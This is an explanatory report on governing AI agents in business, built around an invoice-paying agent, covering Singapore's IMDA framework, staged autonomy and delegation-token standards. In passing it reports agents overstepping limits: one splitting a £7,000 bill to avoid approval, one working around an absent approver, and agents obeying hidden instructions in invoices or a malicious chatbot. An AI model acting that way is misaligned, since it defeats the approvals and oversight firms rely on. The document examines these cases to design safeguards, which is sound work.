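Here w is the probability that the rule is bad, R is what a bad rule wastes before someone withdraws it, and q is the chance that waiting would reveal the flaw. L is the loss and e is the share of it that the rule prevents. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

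| Change to the example | Acting now is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| The regulator can withdraw a bad rule after it has wasted only 2 units | 0.016 |
| Waiting would reveal a flaw only half the time | 0.04 |
| The rule prevents only half the loss | 0.16 |
| A bad rule is hard to repeal and wastes 40 units | 0.32 |

The threshold depends most on whether the rule can be reversed. It is one-twentieth as high for a rule that a regulator can drop quickly as for one that stays in place and does damage for years.

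Fast growth in the risk also limits how long a regulator can reasonably wait. If the chance of the loss is 2% in the first quarter and doubles every quarter, the total chance is about 6% over half a year and 13% over nine months. In the basic example, it would be reasonable to wait half a year but not nine months. METR's doubling time doesn't measure how fast this risk grows, since an agent that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause a loss.

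Nobody knows p for any real rule. It cannot be calculated from the 44 incidents because METR did not count the tasks that went well. This is a reason to start with measures that would produce the missing figures.

| Measure | What it costs if it proves unnecessary | What waiting would teach |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what agents do | Storage, and some risk to private data | Very little, and unrecorded actions stay unknown |
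| A named owner for each agent | A little staff time | Very little |
| Incident reports | Staff time and some embarrassment | Very little, since the reports are the source of the lesson |
| Detailed technical mandates | Firms build the wrong controls and have to replace them | Which controls work |
| Licences | Delayed products and fewer small competitors | Which agents are dangerous enough to need one |

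The firm with the invoice agent could adopt the first three measures in a week. It needs to keep a log, name someone who can switch the agent off, and record what goes wrong. If agents turn out to be harmless, the firm will have lost very little.

Detailed mandates are riskier because the technology keeps changing. A rule that a person must approve every tool call might have seemed sensible when agents made ten calls a day. With an agent that drafts 500 invoices a day, reviewers would mostly approve calls without checking them. Firms would also have built their systems around the approval step, which would make the rule harder to repeal.

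Licences have a similar problem, and they also favour large firms. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a developer earns back much of a new model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Every week of delay is therefore expensive. Ball's argument concerns the largest developers, which can at least pay for lawyers. An application that costs £200,000 is a nuisance for OpenAI but might bankrupt a small company that makes accounting software. Large firms that already have licences also have a reason to defend the system.

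People who favour licences anyway usually think the possible loss is far greater than 50 units. If it is 5,000, even the rule that wastes 40 units is worth having when p is above 0.0032. The size of the possible loss is the main disagreement that divides Narayanan and Kapoor from those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" out of fear of losing control of AI. The calculation can't settle that disagreement. Unless someone also asks how much of the loss a rule would prevent, a large enough loss would justify almost any rule, even one that prevents nothing.

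The cheap measures are urgent for agents that firms buy and use, but licensing is not. The most advanced agents inside AI companies are a harder case, because the possible loss is larger and outsiders learn about problems late. A government that feels it has to regulate those agents before it knows enough could make its rule expire unless legislators renew it after seeing the incident reports.

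## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

Singapore's government recommends that organisations using agents keep a log, name an owner and provide a way to report failures, among other measures. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presented it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses deploying agents. It is for organisations that build or buy agents, such as the firm with the invoice agent.

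IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies commented. It now covers the risks of several agents working together and of agents bought from outside suppliers. IMDA also added advice on when to put a limit in software instead of a prompt, a review process for changes to a running agent, and ways to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention. The new version includes 13 case studies from companies and public bodies, and one by IMDA on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant launched with few security controls. An update on 5 June added another case study, from the drug company MSD.

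The guidance has four parts. Organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and enable users to act responsibly.

### Setting the limits

The first part starts with whether an agent should do the job at all, since ordinary software handles some tasks better. A supplier that sends an identical bill every month probably doesn't need an agent to read it. For the remaining tasks, IMDA lists factors that make harm more likely or more serious:

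| Factor | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Low; IMDA's own example of work that needs high accuracy is financial transactions |
| Reading or changing data | It sends money as well as reading records |
| Reversibility | The firm may never recover a payment to the wrong account |
| Exposure to outsiders | Anyone can email it an invoice |
| Outside supplier | The firm sees only what the product maker shows it |
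| Complexity | Fairly low, with one agent and a few steps |

IMDA gives no formula for combining these factors and no threshold for acceptable risk, so each organisation has to judge whether the risk left after its precautions is tolerable. Two similar firms could both follow the guidance carefully, yet one could set a spending limit of £500 and the other £50,000.

The framework is more definite about how to set a limit. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires and follow a fixed procedure where one exists, and staff should be able to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces, so the £5,000 limit belongs in the payment tool and not only in the agent's instructions. The agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department, although the technical means for this are still developing. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an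 agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who may approve payments up to £1,000 could not set the invoice agent's limit at £5,000.

IMDA also suggests tracing how untrusted material could move through the system. In the invoice agent, it could move from a supplier's PDF through the model to the payment tool. The model has to read the supplier's text, so the best place for a check is just before the payment, where software can compare the bank account with the one on file.

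### Who owns the agent and which payments need approval

To make people accountable, IMDA divides responsibilities among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. At the firm, the finance director could decide that an agent may pay suppliers and set a limit on its payments. The staff who configure the agent would test and monitor it, security staff would try to break it, and accounts staff would report its mistakes. One person, perhaps the head of accounts, should still be responsible for the whole arrangement. PwC Singapore, for example, made a "use case owner" responsible for the proper use and human oversight of an agent that drafts reports.

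The firm also needs terms with the supplier on security, performance and data protection. IMDA advises firms to ask for logs of the agent's tool calls and for narrowly limited access keys. If the supplier can't provide them, the firm should consider another product or use the agent for a smaller job.

The guidance is less clear about which payments a person must approve. IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and lists "making payments" as an example of an irreversible one. But its examples of levels of human involvement include an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. MDDI was stricter in a written parliamentary answer on 6 May 2026, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review.

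On the strict reading, the invoice agent could not pay the cleaning company's £1,840 by itself, and the firm might as well use a program that only drafts payments. A more workable reading is that a person must set the limits in advance and approve individual payments that are large or unusual. For the firm, these payments would include any bill of £5,000 or more, a first payment to a new supplier, a payment to a changed bank account and a second payment against the same invoice. The check on second payments would have caught the £7,000 bill that the agent split in two.

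An approver may also be unavailable. IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed approval for the change from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step. IMDA's framework recommends blocking an action by default when no supervisor can be reached. The invoice agent should therefore hold a payment overnight, even if that means paying late.

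### Testing, rollout and training

IMDA recommends testing the agent's whole course of work as well as its final answer. The firm could run these trials on a copy of its accounts system with a dummy connection to the bank:

| What to test | Trial for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The complete task | Process a month of past invoices and compare the results with what staff paid |
| Obedience to policy | Submit a £7,000 bill and see whether the agent asks for approval or splits it |
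| Use of tools | Check that it looks up the supplier before it pays, and pays the right account |
| Response to errors and odd cases | Submit duplicate numbers, suppliers with similar names and a PDF with hidden instructions |

Because an agent can behave differently on the same input, the firm should repeat each trial. IMDA still expects tests to miss some problems, so it recommends a gradual rollout that limits the users, tools or systems involved at first. The invoice agent could start by drafting payments, then pay bills under £500 from ten long-standing suppliers, and only later pay bills of up to £5,000.

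Once the agent is running, the firm should set alerts for events such as too many payment attempts in a short time. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should stop the agent until someone has investigated. Nobody should be able to delete the log of a failure. The firm should also review changes to the agent, though a small prompt edit may need only a light review while a new model may need a full one. The vendor can change the model on its own, so the contract should probably require it to notify the firm.

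The fourth part covers what people are told. Accounts staff should know what the agent may do, which data it uses, how it commonly fails and whom to contact when it does. IMDA wants people to learn this while they are dealing with the agent, not from a separate document. The cleaning company should therefore see a notice that an agent reads its invoices, with the name of someone to call if a payment doesn't arrive.

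IMDA also worries that staff will forget how to do the work, particularly if agents take over the simple tasks on which new employees learn. Staff need to be able to pay suppliers by hand if the agent fails. They also need that skill to check the agent's work, because a reviewer who has never matched an invoice to a supplier may not recognise a bad match.

### What three organisations did

Dayos, a company that automates office work, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security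 changes. Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

Those figures measure cost and speed. Dayos audits a sample of the automated requests every two weeks, but the case study does not give the number of errors found. The treatment of password resets is also questionable, because the agent's proposed action is confirmed by the person who made the request, which is little protection if that person is an impostor. Dayos can reverse the reset, but not any copying of files in the meantime.

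Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at the base salaries plus a margin. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected part of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation and records the attempt.

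The invoice agent would benefit from a similar ceiling. If the finance director authorised £60,000 each week, a flood of payments just under £5,000 would stop at the twelfth or thirteenth instead of running into the millions. But a ceiling on the total does not ensure that each payment is correct. If salaries total £400,000 and the ceiling allows a 5% margin, an agent could overpay one employee by £20,000 without exceeding it, unless another check caught the error. IMDA's account of Terminal 3 gives no figures for blocked actions, wrong payments or attempted attacks.

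Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in phases. From October 2025 it allowed only its own staff to use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that time it built central logging and a list of approved connections. It is now starting to extend the agents to other government agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech learned in the first phase that constant approval requests tired people out, so it now lets users run agents in a restricted environment where some commands need no approval. It doesn't report how often the agents went wrong in either phase.

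The most candid case study describes Google's test, with Singapore government agencies, of agents that operate a web browser. When helping with applications for social assistance, the agent included unnecessary personal details in "a significant number of cases". In another test, it sometimes followed a malicious chatbot's instruction to visit an arbitrary web address. Even this case study gives no error rates, so the case studies are useful as design examples but very weak evidence that the framework prevents harm.

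### Whether the reviewers are still checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well so far. It threatens any framework that relies on human checkpoints, because reviewers have little reason to keep checking an agent that performs well. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, training them to recognise common failures, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'.

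A low rejection rate is hard to interpret. If 1% of the invoice agent's drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject 1% of them, and has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject in the first hundred. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would also reject nothing. Response times help a little more, since nobody can check a complicated invoice in two seconds, but a slow reviewer may have been away from the desk.

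The firm could learn more by putting known bad invoices into the queue, with payment blocked. If a reviewer approved 8 out of 20, reviewers would be missing roughly two in five errors of that kind. IMDA doesn't list this check, although it would fit easily among the audits of human oversight that it recommends.

IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains a complicated command in plain language before the user approves it. This helps only if the explanation is correct. An invoice agent that mixes up two suppliers with similar names may write a clear, reassuring summary about the wrong one. Ordinary software should take the name, amount and bank account directly from the invoice and the supplier record, and show them beside the agent's summary.

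Asking reviewers for fewer approvals may be the best way to reduce automation bias. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale. A reviewer who sees ten unusual payments a day instead of 500 routine ones can spend several minutes on each. Software limits must then catch problems in the routine payments, which is a good reason to test those limits first.

### Several agents at once

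Version 1.5 covers groups of agents in more detail. IMDA warns that agents may misunderstand one another, pursue conflicting goals or raise prices together without being told to collude. It recommends testing them as a group, limiting the memory they share, making them exchange structured data instead of free text, and keeping a central list of all the organisation's agents.

These measures work best when one organisation controls every agent. A firm could test its invoice agent together with its cash management agent and find that the first pays bills from an account the second has just emptied. It could not do the same for the agents of fifty firms, which might all withdraw money from one bank. IMDA acknowledges that such outcomes are harder to anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, but it advises each organisation separately, and the framework makes nobody responsible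 for monitoring all of them.

MSD deals with the problem mostly by preventing the interaction. Agents that come with outside software can by default act only inside that software. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, instead gives its 26 agents access to as much company information as possible so that they can coordinate work between teams. This is hard to reconcile with least privilege, and the case study contains no evidence that the benefit is worth the risk. Employees screen incoming messages for the agent that talks to outsiders, but the company expects to drop this control as the agent improves.

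### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked in May what would turn the voluntary framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI named no trigger and said it would keep monitoring how organisations use agents. On 7 July it said that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work, and that guidelines can start as voluntary and later inform policy. In reply to an August question about what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy agents, MDDI said that their controls should match an agent's risks and autonomy. On tighter requirements, it referred to its July answer.

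The government responds to criticism that the framework is weak by arguing that existing law can already be enforced. On 7 May, MDDI said that courts can apply contract law and tort law, which covers harm caused by carelessness, to decide who is liable for harm from language models, but that it was still studying whether the law has gaps. The discussion paper on legal responsibility partly supports this position. It summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, most of whom thought existing legal principles could deal with many cases involving agents.

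The reply is fairly convincing when the firm using the agent bears the loss. If the invoice agent pays another company with the same name as the supplier, the firm still owes the supplier, so it has a good reason to add a check whether or not IMDA recommends one. The reply is less convincing when the harm falls on outsiders. If the agent leaked a customer list, the customers might have to show whether the model, the product or the firm's settings caused the leak. IMDA's working group expected this to be difficult and expensive, and was unsure who should pay when everyone had taken reasonable care and the agent still did something unforeseeable.

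The group also found it hard to determine what level of safeguards is reasonable. The framework could help if courts treat it as a guide to careful practice. If any of its advice becomes compulsory, record-keeping should come first, because the threat of liability is a weak deterrent without evidence.

### Raising autonomy in stages

Another proposal puts more emphasis on how an agent earns greater freedom. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, build their framework on transparency (records of everything the agent does), accountability (records of why, and of who approved it) and trustworthiness (limits and human oversight). An agent moves through four stages as it proves reliable:

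| Stage | What the agent does | The invoice agent at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Advises, while people decide | Flags invoices that look wrong |
| Collaborative | Shares the planning and the work | Drafts payments with the accounts staff |
| Supervised autonomy | Does limited tasks alone, under review | Pays small bills from known suppliers |
| Governed autonomy | Has more freedom within set policies | Pays anything under £5,000 |

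Singapore's guidance already contains much of this, including checkpoints, logs and gradual rollout. The main difference is that IMDA begins with what could go wrong, so a dangerous task may stay with people however well the agent performs, while Cheng and colleagues describe a path towards more autonomy. They still keep some fixed rules, such as referring payments above a threshold to a person. Their paper also shows how a policy can change when it is turned into code. Its table of rules blocks agents from reading files that hold passwords, but its sample code lets them do so with a person's approval.

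Cheng and colleagues say they have not validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives. They also don't specify how much evidence an agent needs to move up a stage. That omission matters because much of the evidence will come from the reviewers. If they approve drafts without reading them, the agent will build a perfect record and gain more freedom.

Even an accurate record takes time to build. To be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in a thousand is wrong, a firm needs about 3,000 consecutive correct payments, assuming that errors are independent and later invoices resemble the earlier ones. An agent that handles 500 invoices a day could reach that number in six days. A firm with 40 invoices a week would need almost a year and a half, and the product maker would probably have changed the model by then.

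## Identity, delegated authority and records: the standards being written

A bank, supplier or investigator looking at a payment made by an AI agent needs to know which agent made it, for whom, and with what permission. Singapore's framework advises firms to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department. Standards bodies, companies and the US government are still developing the technical means to do this.

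Many firms cannot even tell which agent acted. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents a person's own login as a common pattern. A bank dealing with such an agent sees only the person. Giving the agent a separate login would fix this, but the bank still wouldn't know who had set the agent to work, or whether that person had the authority to approve, say, a £4,000 transfer.

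### Identifiers, logs and shared systems

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier lets other parties see that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses the agent's activity as it happens, and an activity log records it for later. The invoice agent could attach an identifier to each payment, trigger an alert when it pays an unfamiliar supplier, and log both the payment and the alert.

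The bank would learn little from the model's identity alone, because two copies of the same agent can have different tools and instructions. The deployer can see everything the agent does, but a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The bank, for example, sees the transfer but not the PDF that led to it. Chan and colleagues want more work on the side effects of these measures, especially for privacy and the concentration of power, before the measures start.

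*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) extends the idea to shared systems outside the agent, much as the web relies on HTTPS for secure connections. These systems would attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds the strongest convergence on attribution, through identity credentials made for agents, and describes the means of detecting and remedying harm as less mature. A supplier whose payment was misdirected is therefore more likely to learn which agent sent it than to recover the money through such a system.

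*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and others, proposes linking a person to an agent through three credentials, one for the user, one for the agent and one that records what the user has authorised the agent to do. The design builds on OpenID Connect, which confirms who has logged in, and OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. The paper also proposes translating instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules. For example, software needs a list of names and an amount before it can enforce "pay the usual couriers", and somebody should check that list.

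### A £5,000 permission and a £500 one

Suppose the accounts manager authorises the invoice agent to spend £5,000 on today's bills, and the agent authorises a second agent to spend £500 of that on paying a courier company. This is a delegation chain, in which authority passes from a person to one agent and then to another. The details below partly follow *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI that also uses an invoice agent as its example.

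Each agent receives a token, a short digital document signed by the firm's authorisation server, which is the program that issues permissions. The signature reveals any change to the token. If the courier agent changed £500 to £5,000 in the token, the signature would no longer match.

1. The manager logs in and approves the job.
2. The server checks that the manager may approve £5,000 and issues a token to the invoice agent.
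3. The invoice agent asks the server for a smaller token for the courier agent. The server refuses any request that goes beyond the first token.
4. The courier agent presents its token, and proof of its own identity, to the payment system. The system checks both, confirms the supplier and amount, and pays a £320 bill.
5. The server and the payment system log their decisions under a shared reference number.

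The two tokens could contain these details:

| Detail | Invoice agent's token | Courier agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for | The accounts manager | The accounts manager |
| Agent | The invoice agent | The courier agent, authorised by the invoice agent |
| Permitted action | Pay approved suppliers | Pay one named courier company |
| Limit | £5,000 in total | £500 in total |
| Where it works | The payment system and authorisation server | The payment system only |
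| Passing authority on | One further agent | Nobody |
| Expires | 10:10 | 10:05 |

The courier agent's token names both the manager and the agent. If it named only the manager, the payment system couldn't distinguish between them, and the agent would in effect be impersonating the manager. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends recording the versions of an agent's code and model, since a product maker can change either without renaming the agent.

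The payment system still applies the firm's own rules. The coalition's sample rule allows a payment only if the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. Under that rule, the system would reject a payment to an unlisted supplier even if the token were valid.

Making every token smaller than the one before it doesn't protect the total. The invoice agent could create eleven helpers with £500 each, and every token would be well within the £5,000 limit. Together the helpers could spend £5,500, and the invoice agent could still spend its own £5,000. The server therefore has to enforce a limit on the whole chain:

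amount already spent + amounts reserved for helpers ≤ £5,000

Once the courier agent has £500, the invoice agent has £4,500 left. If the courier agent spends only £320 before its token expires, the server can release the other £180. Someone has to keep this running total outside the tokens, because a signed token doesn't change when an agent spends money. A limit on the total is a simple example of the policies about sequences of actions discussed earlier.

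### Withdrawing permission and proving what happened

At 10:02 the manager learns that the courier company is disputing its own bill, and withdraws permission. The server should then cancel the invoice agent's token and every token derived from it, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The coalition also recommends tokens that last only seconds or minutes.

The courier agent may not stop immediately. If the payment system checks every payment with the server, it will refuse the next one. If it checks only the signature and expiry time, the agent's token will work until 10:05. An agent that paid a bill every ten seconds could make 18 payments in those three minutes, although the £500 limit would cap the loss. Checking with the server every time, however, means that a server failure would stop legitimate payments. For highly capable agents, the coalition would accept that, and wants the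 system to halt the agent or fall back on human approval when the server fails. Neither method recovers money that has already left the account.

An auditor should be able to tell from the log which agents were active, what permissions they had, whom they acted for, and which rules justified each decision. For the £320 payment, the log should include the manager's approval, both tokens, the payment and the version of the rules in force. It should also include refused requests, since ten failed attempts to pay £5,100 may be the first sign that something is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a record that runs from the source data to the effect of an action, with an entry for every hand-off between agents. Such a record would connect the payment to the invoice that prompted it.

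A payment can be wrong even when a complete log proves it was authorised. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario from a government-backed report in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments that look legitimate in the audit log. Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads the courier agent to pay the same £120 bill twice. The signatures are valid and the total is within the limit, so only a check for duplicate bills would stop the second payment.

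### Why several hand-offs remain hard

One firm controls every system in the example so far. Suppose instead that the courier agent belongs to a logistics company and asks an agent at a third company to settle a customs charge. The three companies need to recognise one another's tokens and interpret the limits the same way. If the third company's system recognises only "may make payments", it will not enforce the £500 limit.

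Existing standards handle one agent acting for one person fairly well. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* warns that identity, accountability and the limits of permission can fragment when agent A passes work to agent B, which calls agent C. The OAuth token exchange standard allows a token to list earlier agents in the chain, but the receiving system is meant to treat them as information only and base its decision on the current agent and the token's main details. The customs company could see that the invoice agent took part, but the standard gives it no basis for refusing the payment for that reason.

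Withdrawing permission is also harder, because the message has to reach every company. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends limiting the number of hand-offs in chains that one organisation controls. Where outside agents are involved, it recommends, at a minimum, only that the organisation limit the scope and duration of the permissions it grants them directly.

An agent may also create sub-agents that nobody records. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one. If a sub-agent uses its creator's token, the log will contain only the creator's name. Stopping the creator might also leave the sub-agent running.

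An agent can also get around its limit without any token gaining authority. The courier agent, which may spend only £500, could ask the invoice agent to pay a £3,000 bill, and the invoice agent, which has enough authority, might comply. Security engineers would call the invoice agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The payment system can catch the problem only if the request still carries the courier agent's identity and limit. NIST's August article points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry details of the original authorisation along the chain.

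A firm can avoid much of this by keeping its chains short. The courier agent could check the bills and return drafts, and the invoice agent could make all payments under one set of rules. The firm would lose some speed, but only one agent would have access to money.

### Receipts that someone else can check

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, June 2026) proposes AgentBound, software that adds a decision about whether an agent should use a permission it already has. Two of the three authors work at eBay. AgentBound checks each proposed action against the agent's delegated permission, the owner's signed rules, and the receiving site's description of what the action does and whether it is reversible, then applies the strictest result. If the invoice agent's token allows a £4,000 payment but the firm's rules require review, the payment waits. A reviewer's approval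 cannot override a limit in the token.

AgentBound then creates a receipt containing the action, the outcome of each check, and references to the exact versions of the permission and rules. The agent signs it first, then AgentBound signs the whole record, including the agent's signature. An auditor who has the old rules can run the same action through them and see whether the result matches. One sample receipt covers an advertising agent's request to launch a campaign. The agent's permission allows the launch, version 3 of the owner's rules calls for review, and the final decision is to require human approval.

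The design also suits agents that work when nobody is logged in. The owner grants a long-term permission that cannot itself trigger a payment. Before each run, AgentBound uses it to issue a short-lived permission tied to the latest rules. If the manager lowers the invoice agent's limit to £2,000 in the evening, the midnight run will use the new limit without a fresh authorisation.

Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for AgentBound that would measure, among other things, the share of correct decisions and the share of rule-breaking actions that get through. They report no test results, so there is no evidence yet of how well AgentBound works or how much it slows an agent down.

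An "independently verified" receipt can show only that certain rules produced a certain answer from the recorded facts. If the supplier's bank account was already wrong in the firm's records, repeating the check will give the same wrong answer. The auditor must also trust that nobody stole the signing keys and that every payment passed through AgentBound. The system cannot detect hidden instructions in an invoice, although it could block the resulting payment if a rule forbids it.

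### What NIST wants to adapt

In February 2026, four NIST staff proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, cover how to identify agents, control what they may do, link them to users, log their actions and track the data that influenced them. Their concept paper is a draft for public comment and imposes no requirements. It lists standards that a firm could combine, several of which would have a place in the invoice agent's chain:

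| Existing standard or protocol | Possible use |
|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Confirm that the manager has logged in |
| OAuth | Issue tokens with limited permissions |
| SPIFFE | Give the running agent an identity that other software can verify |
| SCIM | Create the agent's account in several systems, and remove it later |
| Next Generation Access Control | Apply rules based on the user, agent and resource |
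| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connect the agent to its tools and data |

The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control, and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. It would cover the invoice agent but not an unknown supplier's agent that negotiates a bill. Limiting the scope this way is sensible for getting a demonstration built, but it postpones the case in which the parties have the least reason to trust each other.

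Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. The invoice agent's needs are easy to list, but a research agent may need another database halfway through a task, and asking a person every time would soon become tiresome. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says that NIST flags chains of several agents as an open question. But the concept paper covers only the question of how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and does not discuss longer chains.

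NIST's August article argues that many agents can use existing methods, and that firms are repeating old security mistakes. A long-lived access key, for instance, works for anyone who steals it. Newer tokens can require the agent to prove it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The article also warns against asking people for approval too often. Attackers have long sent repeated login requests until a tired user accepts one.

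Some people who commented on the article thought better identity systems would leave a larger problem unsolved. Each step an agent takes may be allowed even though the work as a whole no longer matches what the person authorised. Identity systems do not solve this problem, but a firm still needs them because it cannot tell whether an agent exceeded its authority without knowing whose authority it had.

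The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that people expect detailed results from an identity layer whose use and deployment are still maturing. For example, a standard may already define the right token, but a firm's accounting software may not be able to read it.

### What the NIST initiative had delivered by December

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three pillars, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains the work under each:

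- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while promoting US leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST works with developers to remove obstacles to agents working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
- **Research on security and identity.** NIST studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests.

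When the initiative began, two consultations were already under way, one on agent security and one on the concept paper. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST also planned to start listening sessions in April on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

The published results were more modest:

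| Date in 2026 | Output | Use to a firm with an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| February | Concept paper on agent identity | A list of standards to consider |
| August | First article on agent identity | Warnings about shared logins, broad access and too many approvals |
| September | Final guidelines on protecting tokens | Practical advice, though not only for agents |
| October | Second article on agent identity | Principles for designing an identity system |

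NIST (2026) published the final token guidelines on 15 September. They are relevant to agents but cover online identity and access tokens generally, and NIST had planned to use them in the identity project before the initiative began. The October article was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as "planned" in a notice for a conference session on 10 November. The practice guide, which is supposed to show firms how to build a working system, was therefore still to come.

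Ten months is a short time to write a standard, and the 600 responses may well improve the result. But firms that deploy agents today have to assemble their own controls from general standards. The US government also lacks a unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identity, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

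NIST's work also drew criticism from Parnes (2026), who argued on 3 December in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agency's AI safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, better records at OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had recognised the attack and shared the records.

### Other standards bodies and open protocols

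NIST is one of many organisations in this field. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists at least eight working on AI, as well as various industry groups. Flanagan found less direct duplication than one might expect between the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols.

The IETF's work bears most directly on delegation chains. It maintains OAuth, including the published standards for exchanging tokens and for describing a permission in detail. A detailed permission can specify "pay this courier up to £500", where an older token might only list "payments". IETF groups are also developing Transaction Tokens and a way to identify software that runs across several systems. NIST's August article describes both as emerging, so firms should be wary of vendors that present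 them as settled.

The main ISO/IEC standard in this area, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. A firm can use it to decide who owns the invoice agent, but it does not define the token that the agent should show a bank. A certificate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the £500 limit works.

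CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are responsible for standards to support the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it follows an officially recognised European standard for that requirement. The invoice agent is not on the high-risk list, so these standards would affect it mainly if suppliers used the same controls across all their products.

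The Agentic AI Foundation, set up under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, oversees open-source projects, including MCP. Because MCP is a shared protocol, the accounting product's maker does not have to build a separate connection for each tool. MCP uses OAuth to authorise access but does not ensure that the permission is narrow. A product could use MCP correctly and still give the invoice agent access to every account the firm holds.

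*Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes further systems for trust and human approval being built by GLEIF, which manages identifiers for organisations; the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards; and the identity company iProov. A customer's shopping agent may need such tools more than the invoice agent does. NIST notes that a shop may be unable to tell an agent from a person when the customer has shared a password, and that FIDO's work on agents is still at an early stage.

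### How a voluntary standard comes to matter

Purchasing is often the quickest way to get a standard adopted, because a customer can require it without waiting for a law. The firm buying the invoice agent could require a separate identity, short-lived tokens and an exportable log in the contract. A small customer may have little influence, but a government or a large bank has much more. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the September guidelines give federal agencies and their cloud providers recommendations for issuing, checking and withdrawing tokens. If a cloud provider changes its product for those agencies, giving every customer the same version may be cheaper.

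A payment network can also make a standard compulsory in practice without legislation. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as an emerging way to recognise known agents. If a network someday accepted only agents that used its protocol, shops and developers would have to follow it.

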